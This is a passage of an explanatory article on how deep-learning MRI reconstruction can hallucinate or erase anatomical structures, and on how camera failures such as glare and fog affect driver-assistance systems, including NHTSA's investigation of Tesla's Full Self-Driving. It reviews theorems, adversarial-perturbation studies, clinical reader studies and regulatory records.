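In the example of the scanner with the weak second reading, the two patients differ by 4 in each pixel, but their readings differ by only 0.008. With $\eta = 0.01$, the factor is at least 398. A network that correctly told these patients apart would have to react so strongly to the second reading that noise of 0.008 could make a lesion appear in the healthy patient's image.

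A network that can tell the two patients apart will therefore be very sensitive to noise, so its designer has to compromise between accuracy and stability. Gottschling and colleagues illustrate this with three networks trained on noiseless, slightly noisy and very noisy measurements. The networks trained on noisier measurements were more stable but less accurate.

These theorems usually don't apply to older methods that rely on a simple assumption, such as that an image has few edges, if the measurements suit the assumption. In that case, no two clearly different images that fit the assumption have nearly the same measurement. However, the patient's image has to fit the assumption too.

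Gottschling and colleagues prove that for any method that does well on its training images, there are infinitely many larger collections of images on which it almost always hallucinates. This holds even if the method also does well on every test image, so the problem is not ordinary overfitting. But they construct the larger collections to make the theorem work, and nothing shows that images of real patients form such a collection. They also prove that an algorithm with enough information about the collection could produce networks that do not hallucinate on it.

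The other result is that, under the conditions that produce instability, hallucinations "are not rare events". The theorem shows that random noise causes one with a probability above zero, but that probability could be one in a billion. It approaches 100% for certain noise with a small average offset, but the offset has to point in a harmful direction, and the theorem does not specify how little the noise may vary around it. Measuring how common hallucinations are requires tests on real scans.

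### How large a false detail can be

Iagaru and colleagues ask how wrong a reconstruction could be, given what the scanner measured. They begin with the feasible set $F_y$, which contains every realistic image that fits the measurement $y$ to within the noise. Its diameter is the distance between the two members that differ most. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter for any measurement the scanner could produce:

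$$\text{Kersize} = \sup_{y}\, \text{diam}(F_y)$$

Suppose (5, 5) and (9, 1) are the only realistic images. Both fit a reading of 10 and they differ by 4 in each pixel, so the kernel size is 4. An earlier theorem that the paper builds on shows that no method can keep its worst error below half the kernel size, which is 2 here. The output (7, 3) achieves this limit because it is off by 2 in each pixel whichever image is correct, but it is not one of the realistic images.

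The upper limit assumes that the method's outputs are realistic and consistent. An output is consistent if putting it through the forward model gives back the measurement to within the noise. Under these assumptions, no error or hallucinated detail can be larger than the kernel size. In the example, the method has to output (5, 5) or (9, 1), so its error is at most 4. Without consistency, the limit no longer holds, because the network could output almost anything, regardless of the reading.

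Consistency also limits which details a method can hallucinate. If the noise never exceeds $\epsilon$, the true image and a consistent output must both fit the measurement to within $\epsilon$, so their noise-free measurements differ by at most $2\epsilon$. A consistent reconstruction therefore cannot add or remove a tumour large enough to change the measurement by more than $2\epsilon$.

Smaller details are another matter. Take a measurement that fits more than one realistic image, and choose any size $\eta$ below half the diameter of its feasible set. A method with realistic outputs will hallucinate a detail of size $\eta$ for at least one possible patient and some noise if either of these conditions holds:

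- its output stays within $\eta$ of one fixed image whatever the noise does;
- it is consistent, and all the images it outputs for that measurement are within $\eta$ of one another.

A consistent network that outputs one image per scan always meets the second condition. In the two-pixel case, the theorem only confirms that such a network must be wrong about either the healthy patient or the one with the lesion.

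"Small" means small compared with the feasible set, so a medically important structure can count as small. If the realistic images that fit a scan include one with a tumour and one without, the theorem can apply to the tumour. But the theorem guarantees only that the output is wrong for at least one possible patient. If that patient's anatomy is one in a million, the network could still be accurate for almost all patients.

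A hospital can shrink the feasible set only by measuring more or measuring differently. Adding noise to the training data, a common way to make networks more stable, does not protect against hallucinated structures, because a very stable method meets the first condition.

### Tests on digits and brain scans

Iagaru and colleagues first tested the theory on handwritten digits. They blurred and shrank each image from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12, then trained three copies of a network to restore the original. They added no noise for the first copy, noise of size 0.3 for the second, and noise of size 0.6 for the third. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data but still counted them as realistic images. They inspected the first 100 test results of each copy by eye.

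The copy trained without noise made almost perfect reconstructions with no hallucinations, even of digits outside its training set. No two digits in the collection have the same small version, so the kernel size was zero. The copies trained with noise hallucinated, and the one with more noise did so more often and more seriously, for instance restoring a 4 as a 9. The closest small images differ by only 0.2 to 0.4, so noise of 0.3 can make one look like another.

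This complicates the idea that hallucinations come from gaps in the training data. All three copies had the same gaps, but a gap mattered only when the measurement left some uncertainty about the image. The noiseless case is artificial, though, because every scanner has some noise.

The group hoped to start with an automatic method that works for any reconstruction software. Given a new measurement, a program searches a collection for images that fit it and picks the two that differ most. No reconstruction method can be sure of avoiding an error of half the distance between them for that scan, and a person can compare the pair to see what is in doubt. This estimate of the error is never too high, and it approaches the true value as the collection grows, provided the collection can eventually cover every kind of realistic image. For brain scans, the group used more than 16,500 images from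 the fastMRI collection, simulated an eightfold faster scan, and reconstructed it with a standard network. The search failed on these scans because no two images had measurements so close that noise could account for the difference.

They therefore made the second image by hand. Their other method starts from a finished reconstruction and tests, for example, whether the network might have missed a cyst at a certain spot. The user copies a cyst from another scan, keeps only the part that lies in the null space, pastes that into the reconstruction and blends the edges. The new image fits the measurement almost as well as the old one. If it still looks like a real scan with a cyst, the measurement cannot rule out the cyst. If the cyst has become unrecognisable, the scanner would have registered a real one, and a reconstruction consistent with the measurement would show it.

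The same steps work with two pixels. Starting from (5, 5), a user wants to know whether the network could have missed a spot of brightness 4 on the left, the detail (4, 0). The null part of that detail is (2, −2), and adding it to (5, 5) gives (7, 3), which still sums to 10. The user then has to judge whether (7, 3) could be an image of a real patient.

Iagaru and colleagues pasted blood vessels and a small cyst into scans, removed some vessels, and replaced a ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain. The altered scans looked realistic, but the network's reconstructions did not show the changes. If the altered scan had come from a real patient, the network would have hidden the cyst. In one example, they repeated the reconstruction with ten different noise patterns and the output barely changed, so the error did not depend on the particular noise pattern. A larger mass, however, affected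 the measurement so much that its null part looked quite unlike the original, and a consistent method could not have invented the mass.

They also swapped the ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs that passed their checks. The network's worst error for a pair was usually of the same order as the distance between the two images. It was rarely as low as the theoretical minimum, which is half that distance. It sometimes exceeded the distance itself, which is possible because the two images are only a small part of the feasible set.

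These tests show what the network would miss if such patients existed, but the patients are composites, and the researchers judged by eye whether they looked real. The simulated scan also combined the signals of several receiver coils into one and was eight times faster than normal. Commercial products usually make scans two to four times faster, according to Haller and colleagues, and this smaller speedup leaves a smaller null space.

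The paper acknowledges several limitations. The size of a hallucination depends on how one measures the distance between images. No measure perfectly separates harmful from harmless differences, so medical experts have to decide which sizes matter. Several theorems assume realistic outputs, but there is no general way to verify that an output is realistic. The pasting method works only if the forward model is known and linear. For MRI, the researchers did not know the right noise level, which determines how many images count as fitting a measurement.

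### The trade-off between realism and fidelity

The output (7, 3) halves the worst error in the two-pixel example, but it looks like neither patient's image. Accuracy and realism also conflict in general. Blau and Michaeli proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) that beyond a certain point a method can produce more realistic images only by making them less faithful to the originals.

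They measure realism over many images at once. As *On Perceptual Lossy Compression* (2021) explains, an image can look natural without resembling the particular original it came from. Let $p_X$ be the distribution of real images, $p_{\hat X}$ the distribution of a method's outputs, and $d$ a measure of how much the two differ. Realism is perfect when $d$ is zero. Distortion is the average of some error $\Delta$ between each output and its original. The best realism available at a distortion of at most $D$ is then

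$$P(D) = \min\; d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(X,\hat X)\bigr] \le D$$

Blau and Michaeli show that this curve falls as $D$ rises, and that it is convex for suitable choices of $d$. The result holds for every distortion measure. The conflict tends to be milder for measures that reflect image content, and it gets worse as noise increases.

Now suppose that half of all patients are (9, 1) and the other half are (1, 9). The scanner reads 10 for everyone, so the reading doesn't show which group a patient is in. In each row of the table below except the first, the method chooses between the two outputs at random.

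| Output | Average squared error per pixel | Difference per pixel from the nearest real image |
|---|---|---|
| Always (5, 5) | 16 | 4 |
| (6, 4) or (4, 6) | 17 | 3 |
| (7, 3) or (3, 7) | 20 | 2 |
| (8, 2) or (2, 8) | 25 | 1 |
| (9, 1) or (1, 9) | 32 | 0 |

The first step towards realism adds only 1 to the squared error, while the last step adds 7. Perfect realism doubles the error of the blurred average. It also makes the error harder to notice, because half the patients get a sharp, natural-looking image with the bright spot on the wrong side.

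This matters most for generative models, such as diffusion models, which engineers train to produce samples that look like real images. But the theorem is about averages and does not imply that every realistic image contains a false structure. The blurred average is not safe either, because it hides the bright spot in every patient. Generative models are also not always at the realistic end of the curve. When Iagaru and colleagues tested a diffusion model that sharpens satellite images, its errors were close to the theoretical minimum, which suggests that it mostly produced values near the middle of the possible images.

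A generative model can also produce several images from one measurement. In the example, a radiologist who saw both (9, 1) and (1, 9) would know that the scan had not located the bright spot, whereas either image alone would look conclusive. Iagaru and colleagues caution that the reliability of such a comparison depends on how accurately the model represents real images. A model trained only on (5, 5) would produce that image every time, even for the patient with the lesion, so its consistency would not be evidence that the image was correct.

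## How often hallucinated structures appear in medical scans

A theorem can establish that a network will hallucinate for some patient, but not how often this happens in hospitals. Some researchers try to make experimental networks fail and usually succeed, but failures found this way are a poor guide to how often they occur in practice. Others ask doctors to grade images from commercial products, mostly for sharpness and noise rather than for false anatomy.

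### Three tests of research networks

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) ran three tests on six published networks, four for reconstructing MRI scans and two for CT scans.

In the first test, a program looks for a tiny change $r$ to the patient's image $x$ that alters the reconstruction as much as possible. If $f$ is the forward model and $\Psi$ is the network, the program keeps $r$ small while trying to maximise

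$$\|\Psi(f(x+r)) - \Psi(f(x))\|$$

This is much the same search that produces adversarial perturbations of road signs, but it results in a damaged image instead of a wrong label.

Antun and colleagues searched for perturbations that would disrupt Deep MRI, a network trained on heart scans, and saved perturbations of three strengths. The strongest damaged the reconstruction so badly that a doctor would have rejected it. The weakest was invisible in the input but still produced false features that were hard to dismiss as physically impossible. To test another network, AUTOMAP, they added a small heart symbol to a brain scan. As the perturbation grew, the symbol faded and then disappeared into what looked like ordinary MRI noise, so a radiologist would have little reason to suspect the network.

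The second test checks whether a network preserves a small but plainly visible detail, such as a small tumour. For the detail, Antun and colleagues used playing-card symbols and the letters "CAN U SEE IT". In the third test, they gave the networks more of the scanner's readings than in training, which should help. The table gives the results, with a dash where the paper's main text reports none.

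| Network | Scan and training images | Tiny worst-case change | Small added details | More readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, brains | Detail lost in noise | Preserved | Network cannot accept them |
| Deep MRI | MRI, hearts | False features | Preserved | Image improves |
| MRI-VN | MRI, knees | False features | Moderately degraded | No improvement |
| DAGAN | MRI, brains | – | Badly blurred | Image gets worse |
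| Med 50 | CT, patients | Severe artifacts, but more stable than the three MRI networks above | – | Image gets worse |
| Ell 50 | CT, drawings of ellipses | – | None visible | Image gets worse, most steeply |

AUTOMAP and Deep MRI, the two networks that preserved the added details, were both highly unstable under tiny perturbations. This fits the trade-off between accuracy and stability that Gottschling and colleagues later proved. Ell 50's failure is the least surprising, because it was trained only on images of ellipses. But Deep MRI reproduced letters and card symbols although its training images contained neither, so a network can reconstruct some details that were absent from its training images, provided the scanner measures them well enough.

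The third test matters in practice because some Philips scanners, according to Antun and colleagues, let staff choose how many readings to skip for each scan. A cautious operator who chose a slower scan that skips fewer readings could get a worse image, unless engineers had trained a separate network for that setting.

### How much the worst cases matter

Antun and colleagues argue that instabilities are "not necessarily rare events". When they added random noise to one of the harmful perturbations, the same false feature still appeared, so the network fails across a neighbourhood of inputs. This makes the probability of failure greater than zero, but as with Gottschling and colleagues' theorem, it could still be very small. Antun and colleagues acknowledge that estimating it may be very difficult.

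Their comparison with older software is also uneven, because they designed each perturbation to upset a particular network and then tested a conventional method on the same perturbation. The conventional method reconstructed the image successfully, which rules out the explanation that the scan contained too little information. But this doesn't show how the conventional method would handle a perturbation designed against it, just as a stop sign altered to fool one classifier is a poor test of a detector.

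Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) designed perturbations for each method. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* reports that they found both neural networks and conventional methods vulnerable. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared their networks with total-variation minimisation, an older method that favours images with few edges and has stability guarantees, and found that the networks resisted adversarial perturbations.

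These results are hard to reconcile completely, and *Triggering hallucinations* concludes that researchers have not reached a consensus. Some of the conflict probably comes from differences in the networks tested and the size of the permitted changes. The comparison matters too, since a network can look fragile merely because nobody has attacked the conventional method it is compared with. Antun and colleagues' experiments on six networks show that accurate networks can be badly unstable, but I would not conclude from them that instability is unique to deep learning.

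In the 2026 paper, deliberate changes to the input data for knee and brain scans from the fastMRI collection caused two widely used networks, U-Net and end-to-end VarNet, to produce hallucinations. The altered inputs were practically identical to the originals, with an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 1.00, the highest possible score. The similarity between the networks' reconstructions before and after the change averaged between 0.68 and 0.98, depending on the network and the type of scan. Some distortions looked like brain folds that do not exist, and others changed the apparent shape of a knee joint.

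A hospital would not have the unaltered reconstruction for comparison, so the researchers tested whether it could use a conventional reconstruction of the same data instead. They compared the network's image with the conventional one using three standard quality scores, including SSIM. For nearly every combination of network and data, the scores for provoked hallucinations overlapped almost entirely with those for ordinary reconstructions, so no cut-off would have separated them reliably.

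This is useful evidence against relying on such scores, and it fits the earlier point that small details barely affect them. But the paper's conclusion that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone goes too far, because the researchers used only perturbations that their program had searched for. To support that conclusion, they would have had to add ordinary scanner noise to many scans and count the false structures.

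### False structures that nobody planted

The hallucinations in the 2020 fastMRI challenge are better evidence on this point because nobody was trying to make the networks fail. Iagaru and colleagues note that even some of the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinations. In one published example, the reconstruction shows a sulcus, a groove in the surface of the brain, that is not in the complete scan.

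An extra groove may not affect a diagnosis, but a doctor can't easily spot the error from the image alone because radiologists expect grooves there. The challenge shows that strong networks can hallucinate without an attacker. It does not establish a rate for hospital scans, because its entries were research software and the organisers chose how much data to remove.

*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) explains that a reconstruction relies more on its prior as the scanner collects less data, so hallucinations become more likely at higher accelerations. Tissue features can disappear or appear where they do not belong. At a hundredfold acceleration, networks have erased even large, aggressive brain tumours. When researchers reconstructed the same brain scans at increasing accelerations, abnormal features largely survived until about 24-fold. Those images come from a few selected cases,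 and a small lesion could vanish at a much lower acceleration than a large one.

Some networks translate one type of medical image into another, for example to save the patient a second scan. Cohen and colleagues (2018) showed that such translation can add or remove tumours. The input data constrain these networks unusually little, because part of the image they produce would have to come from a scan that nobody performed. The study therefore illustrates well how learned assumptions can override a patient's anatomy, but it is a poor basis for estimating errors in a product that accelerates MRI two- to fourfold.

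Researchers could learn more about natural failures if they asked doctors to examine the images, but most don't. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reviews 263 studies, 63 of which state how much they accelerated the scan. Its counts imply that 17 of the 63 included any assessment by human readers:

- 7 of 32 studies with accelerations from twofold up to, but not including, fourfold
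- 5 of 17 from fourfold up to, but not including, eightfold
- 5 of 14 at eightfold or more.

Reader assessment was somewhat more common at high acceleration, where hallucinations are a bigger concern, but nine of the 14 studies there reported no reader assessment. The reviewers treat their counts as lower bounds because they may have missed some assessments when screening the papers. Still, researchers would have found more of their mistakes if they had relied less on automatic scores.

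### New artifacts in a commercial product

Hospitals generally use much lower accelerations. One of the better-studied products is Deep Resolve Boost, made by Siemens Healthineers and cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. According to *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* (Ruff, Hauser and colleagues, 2025), the software alternates between making the image agree with the scanner's measurements and cleaning it up with a neural network. Siemens trained the network on more than 25,000 complete image slices from volunteers.

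The first step should rule out large false structures, though not small ones. The training images may matter too. If most of the volunteers were healthy, as volunteers tend to be, the network had few lesions to learn from.

Hakim, Rohner and colleagues tested the same product for neuroradiology. Iagaru and colleagues quote them as finding good or fair image quality in 94.5% of cases with accelerated scans, and quality at least as good as with standard scanning in 95.7% of sequences. But new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, and artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. Several regions were also harder to see, including the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum.

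Both findings can be true, because an image can have less grain and better overall quality while containing a new flaw in one corner. The percentages are also of different things. A sequence is a series of images with one kind of contrast, and a brain examination usually includes several sequences, so 84.8% of sequences does not mean 84.8% of patients. The quoted passage gives neither the number of patients nor the number of sequences.

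A new artifact might be a streak, a patch of uneven brightness or a blurred boundary that any radiologist would recognise, rather than a false lesion. Iagaru and colleagues treat all these artifacts as hallucinations when they introduce the quotation as evidence that hallucinations in MRI "are not rare events". The quoted passage does not support that, because it does not give the share of new artifacts that looked like disease or the share that would have changed a diagnosis.

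Hakim and colleagues published accelerated scans of two patients with new marks in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for abnormal tissue. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there. These cases are persuasive evidence that the acceleration software can create misleading marks, and they show how a radiologist might catch them. Comparing sequences is less reliable if the hospital accelerates all of them with the same software, because the comparison images may contain similar errors.

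Bosbach and colleagues report a case from Bern in which a patient had a hip MR arthrogram, an MRI scan taken after doctors inject contrast fluid into the joint. The accelerated image falsely showed delamination, meaning that a layer of cartilage seemed to have come away. This case proves that a commercial product can produce a false finding with an obvious clinical meaning, but it doesn't show how many hip scans were accurate.

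### What readers have and haven't checked

Most reader studies of these products are favourable. In *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI*, doctors scanned 166 patients twice, once with a conventional fast sequence and once with an even faster one reconstructed by deep learning. Three readers found that the deep learning images had fewer artifacts, better overall quality and clearer anatomy.

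That result and the 84.8% from Hakim and colleagues involve different body parts, sequences and measures, so they may not conflict. The readers of the abdominal scans graded images on a five-point scale. If a network removes several obvious streaks and adds one convincing false detail, a reader could reasonably give its image the better grade, because an artifact score reflects only the artifacts that readers notice.

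Ruff and colleagues ran a smaller study that comes closer to a clinical decision. They scanned 33 patients within 48 hours of surgery for a tumour inside the skull, using both a conventional protocol and a faster one with Deep Resolve Boost. The faster protocol cut scan times by an average of 42% on the weaker 1.5-tesla scanner and 29% on the 3-tesla scanner. Four specialists who did not know which protocol had produced each image strongly preferred the deep learning versions, by as much as 97% for one type of image.

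The specialists also looked for tumour left after surgery. Their assessments were similar at 3 tesla, but at 1.5 tesla they detected more residual tumour on the deep learning images. The difference was largest for the neurosurgeon, who found it in four more cases.

Those extra findings could be real tumour that the conventional scan missed, which would make the software very valuable, or they could be false and might expose a patient to unnecessary treatment. The readers judged each set of images against scans from before the operation, but those scans can't reliably show what a small bright area at the edge of the wound is. The network also may not be responsible for all the differences, because at 1.5 tesla the conventional and accelerated T1 images came from different kinds of sequence, as the product did not support the conventional one.

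Readers' preference for an image is weak evidence that it is accurate, because stronger edges make a picture more pleasant to look at whether or not the scanner measured anything extra. *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* reports that two readers generally found deep learning images of the eye socket sharper, but their confidence in detecting abnormalities did not change. They disagreed about detail within the tissue. One preferred the deep learning version for most image types, while the other gave it lower scores for several.

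A better design counts lesions and checks them against a separate scan. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) did this for microbleeds, tiny spots of past bleeding in the brain. They used another type of MRI scan as the reference for 69 patients and found that a newer reconstruction method improved detection. The same group's *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (2025) reports a similar improvement in 47 patients. But both studies compared the newer method with another deep learning reconstruction, so the results suggest that the newer software is better than the older without showing how either would compare with a full conventional scan.

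### How good the evidence on certified tools is

In 2025, seven doctors published a review of certified tools for accelerating MRI. They asked the manufacturers for every peer-reviewed study of their products and collected 93, covering more than 12,000 patients. Of these studies, 94% included a visual assessment of image quality, and 90% measured signal or contrast against noise over large regions.

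Only 27 of the 93 studies (29%) clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions. 31% did not, and the reviewers could not tell for the remaining 40%. Studies of tools from scanner manufacturers clearly included this analysis less often (22%) than studies of tools from independent companies (82%), but only 11 studies covered independent tools.

Many of the other studies did assess some kind of diagnosis, but the overall diagnosis can stay the same even when a network removes one small lesion from a patient who has several. The reviewers give an example in which five of 94 brain metastases were missed on accelerated scans of 33 patients. The smallest and faintest were the most likely to be missed. Missing one metastasis may not matter much for a patient already known to have ten, but it could matter a great deal for a patient with no known metastases.

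The five misses are not a general error rate for AI acceleration, because the study used an unusual fast protocol. It reduced resolution partly in a direction that saves no scanning time. The lower resolution may have erased some of the metastases before the network received the data.

The reviewers judge that hallucinations are probably rare at the usual two- to fourfold accelerations. Their reasons are sensible but limited. Radiologists can become suspicious if a structure appears in only one slice or one type of image, and the specially designed noise that disrupted Antun and colleagues' networks is very unlikely to occur in a real scanner.

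The reviewers also state that nobody has reported hallucinations from commercial tools used with recommended protocols. That claim is harder to accept without qualification, because the Bern case involved a commercial product and the review itself contains troubling images. In one patient, a conventional scan showed several probable tiny brain metastases, which were missing from a follow-up scan with a commercial AI tool but visible again on a later conventional scan. The spots had almost certainly been there all along. A difference in slice position could also have made them disappear, but the reviewers checked for that.

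In another patient, an accelerated scan of the lower spine seemed to show a tumour-like structure inside the spinal canal. A conventional scan several days later was normal. The network may not have caused this error, because shortening a scan can change how moving spinal fluid appears, whatever software reconstructs the image. In a third example, small brain lesions looked fainter when a commercial tool cut the scan from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds, a nearly fivefold speed-up that is just outside the usual range.

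The reviewers may define "recommended protocols" more narrowly, in a way that excludes such cases. Even so, a lack of reports does not show that hallucinated structures are rare, especially when only 29% of studies clearly looked at small lesions. Two of the seven reviewers also disclosed financial ties to medical AI companies. These ties are no reason to dismiss their judgement, but they are another reason to test it properly, which the reviewers themselves say is still needed because they present it as a hypothesis.

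### Whether anyone can state a rate

These studies can't be used to estimate the rate of hallucinated lesions in commercial MRI products. "Probably rare" is a reasonable expert guess at twofold to fourfold acceleration, and the reader studies don't contradict it. But "rare" could mean one scan in 100 or one in 100,000. A hospital that performs tens of thousands of scans a year would have hundreds of affected scans annually at the first rate and, on average, less than one at the second.

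Small studies cannot narrow this down much. Suppose a product hallucinates a lesion in a fraction $p$ of scans, and researchers check $n$ independent scans thoroughly. The probability that they find no hallucinations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit for a study that finds none:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If Ruff and colleagues had checked one scan from each of their 33 patients and found nothing false, the true rate could still have been as high as about 9%. For the 166 patients with abdominal scans, the limit would be about 1.8%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 scans without a hallucination. The 93 studies included 12,000 patients, which would be more than enough, but nobody systematically checked each patient for false and missing lesions.

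The error rate would also depend on whether errors are counted per image, per sequence or per patient. These rates could differ several-fold, as the figures from Hakim and colleagues illustrate. Missing lesions need their own denominator, because a network can't remove a lesion from a patient who has none. A product tested mostly on healthy people could have a very low overall error rate and still erase one in 20 small metastases.

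Harm reports filed with regulators are unlikely to show how often hallucinated structures appear. Someone has to notice an error before reporting it, and convincing hallucinations are easy to miss. The reports also rarely include a count of the scans that went well.

Checking is even harder in routine use, because a hospital that adopts an accelerated sequence usually stops taking the longer scan that would provide the best comparison. With many manufacturers' tools, radiologists also cannot see the data that went into the network. A convincing study would need both scans from several thousand patients, including many with small lesions, and readers would have to mark every structure that appears in only one scan. Because the conventional image can also be wrong, researchers would need a third scan or later follow-up to determine which image was correct when the two differed.

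## What happens when cameras and other sensors fail

A car's camera can collect too little data by accident, as a medical scanner may do by design. Low sun or fog removes detail from the picture, and the network computes an answer from what is left.

### What the network receives

It helps to sort sensor errors by the numbers the network receives, because its answer depends only on those numbers. A mechanic also needs to know whether the cause was dirt or a loose cable.

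An image can be saturated, blurred or partly blocked. Each pixel on a camera chip measures light only up to a limit, above which it is saturated. If the limit is 10,000 units, a bright sky at 30,000 and the white side of a lorry at 12,000 are both recorded as 10,000, so the lorry can't be distinguished from the sky. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels. Dirt covers some of them completely, and so can moisture inside the camera. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* (2026), condensation can form between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, and the car sometimes fails to detect it.

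Frames can also go missing. If the software fills the gap with the last good frame, the network receives a sharp but outdated image. At 65 mph a car covers about 15 metres in half a second, so a stopped lorry in a frame half a second old looks about 15 metres further away than it is.

Miscalibrated and mistimed data can also look perfect. A knock that turns a camera by one degree shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres, a quarter of a typical lane. Many driverless cars also carry radar, which measures distance with radio waves, and lidar, which uses laser pulses. If the lidar's clock runs a tenth of a second behind the camera's, the positions they measure for an oncoming car closing at 50 metres per second will differ by 5 metres.

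Finally, the sensors may disagree, for example when the camera shows a clear road but the radar detects an obstacle. One of them is probably working, but the software needs a rule for deciding which.

In spoofing, an attacker sends the sensor a false signal, such as laser pulses timed to look like a lidar's own echoes. The attacker chooses the resulting readings, which may be the same as those from a fault. Nassi and colleagues projected images of pedestrians onto the road, which is a little different because the camera accurately recorded the light that was there.

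If a network misses something rare, such as an overturned lorry, in a sharp, well-lit picture, the sensor has not failed, so cleaning the lens or adding a second camera of the same kind will not help.

### Why a blinded camera can report an empty road

A network applies the same calculations to any image of the right size, so it produces a result even when the image is entirely white. Engineers can add an output that signals an unusable image, but they have to design and train it separately. Without that output, a classifier still assigns probabilities that add up to 100% across its usual categories, and its confidence may barely fall in fog.

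An object detector can fail in a worse way by returning an empty list. Suppose it gives a lorry a score of 0.9 in good light and 0.3 in glare, and the software discards every box that scores below 0.5. In glare, the planning software would receive the same empty list as it would on an open road.

Missed objects are harder to catch than false ones, because a false detection comes with a bounding box and a confidence score that other software can compare with the next frame, and a missed object leaves nothing to compare. A car that detects a nonexistent object may brake for no reason, which is dangerous if someone is following closely, while a car that misses a real lorry carries on at full speed.

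The same empty list can mean very different things. Suppose there is a vehicle close ahead 10% of the time, and the detector never reports one that isn't there. If it misses one vehicle in 1,000 in clear weather, then after an empty list the chance that a vehicle is there anyway is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.001}{0.1 \times 0.001 + 0.9} \approx 0.00011$$

or about 1 in 9,000. If glare makes the detector miss half of all vehicles, the chance becomes

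$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 0.053$$

which is about 1 in 19. The car needs some separate sign that the cameras are seeing badly, because the list itself doesn't contain one.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's degradation detection system is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver in time to take over. Tesla developed the system in mid-2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone.

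In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of whether Full Self-Driving (FSD) copes with reduced visibility, after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The case now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is examining six more that may be related.

NHTSA is concerned, based on the crashes it has reviewed, that the system fails to detect glare and "airborne obscurants", such as fog and dust, or warns the driver too late. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

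At 65 mph a car travels 29 metres per second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers about 44 metres before touching the brake, and a hard stop on a dry road takes about 60 more. To avoid a stationary lorry by braking, the driver therefore needs a warning when the car is at least about 104 metres away, or about 3.6 seconds before it would reach the lorry at that speed. A driver who has stopped watching the road needs more time.

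Earlier warnings bring more false alarms. Suppose the cameras are badly degraded for one minute in every 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of the bad minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the good ones. Over 1,000 minutes it gives about one correct alert and ten false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it, so engineers have a reason to raise the threshold or make the alert less intrusive, and either change makes a real problem easier to miss.

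In its July 2026 information request, NHTSA asks Tesla about this trade-off. The agency wants the thresholds, misses and false alarms of two detectors that Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and the number of training images that show fog, glare or dust. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the system missed more as a result. NHTSA also asks about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An alert without a chime is easier to overlook, but Tesla's reasons for the change are not public.

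Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented those three, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts to it. Going by Tesla's analysis, the update would probably have made no difference in the other six.

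None of this establishes that the cars are defective. Nor can a crash rate be calculated from nine incidents among 3.2 million cars without knowing how many miles FSD drove in glare, fog and dust. People also crash in those conditions. The true count may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

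### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla did not immediately comment when Bloomberg asked about the upgrade, according to *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (Transport Topics, 2026). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had answered the general criticism on an earnings call in April 2025, when an analyst asked how cars with only cameras would handle sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera" (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025).

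Musk said a photo taken into the sun looks washed out because of the processing that turns the chip's light counts into a picture. Tesla's software skips that step and works from the counts directly, which Musk called "direct photon counting". He added that the cars probably see slightly better than the average person in fog.

The explanation is plausible for some glare. If the chip records 9,000 units of light for the lorry and 9,500 for the sky, processing might turn both into the same white, but a network that receives the raw counts could still tell them apart. If both reach the chip's limit of 10,000, the difference is lost before any software runs. Fog is even harder to handle because it scatters the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla which cars have the feature, whether the cars in the nine crashes had it, and whether it would have helped.

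On the same call, Musk compared the car's cameras and network to a person's eyes and brain, and said both would have the same strengths and weaknesses. The comparison doesn't really address NHTSA's concern, though it is a fair reply to anyone who expects a car to see through fog. A dazzled driver usually knows it and slows down, whereas NHTSA suspects that the car often fails to detect the problem.

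Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those about individual crashes, changes to the system and the reduction of false alarms. As of early December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or closed the case, and Tesla's answers were not public. Electrek reports that the agency usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which here would be by about September 2027, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

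### A pedestrian the sensors did detect

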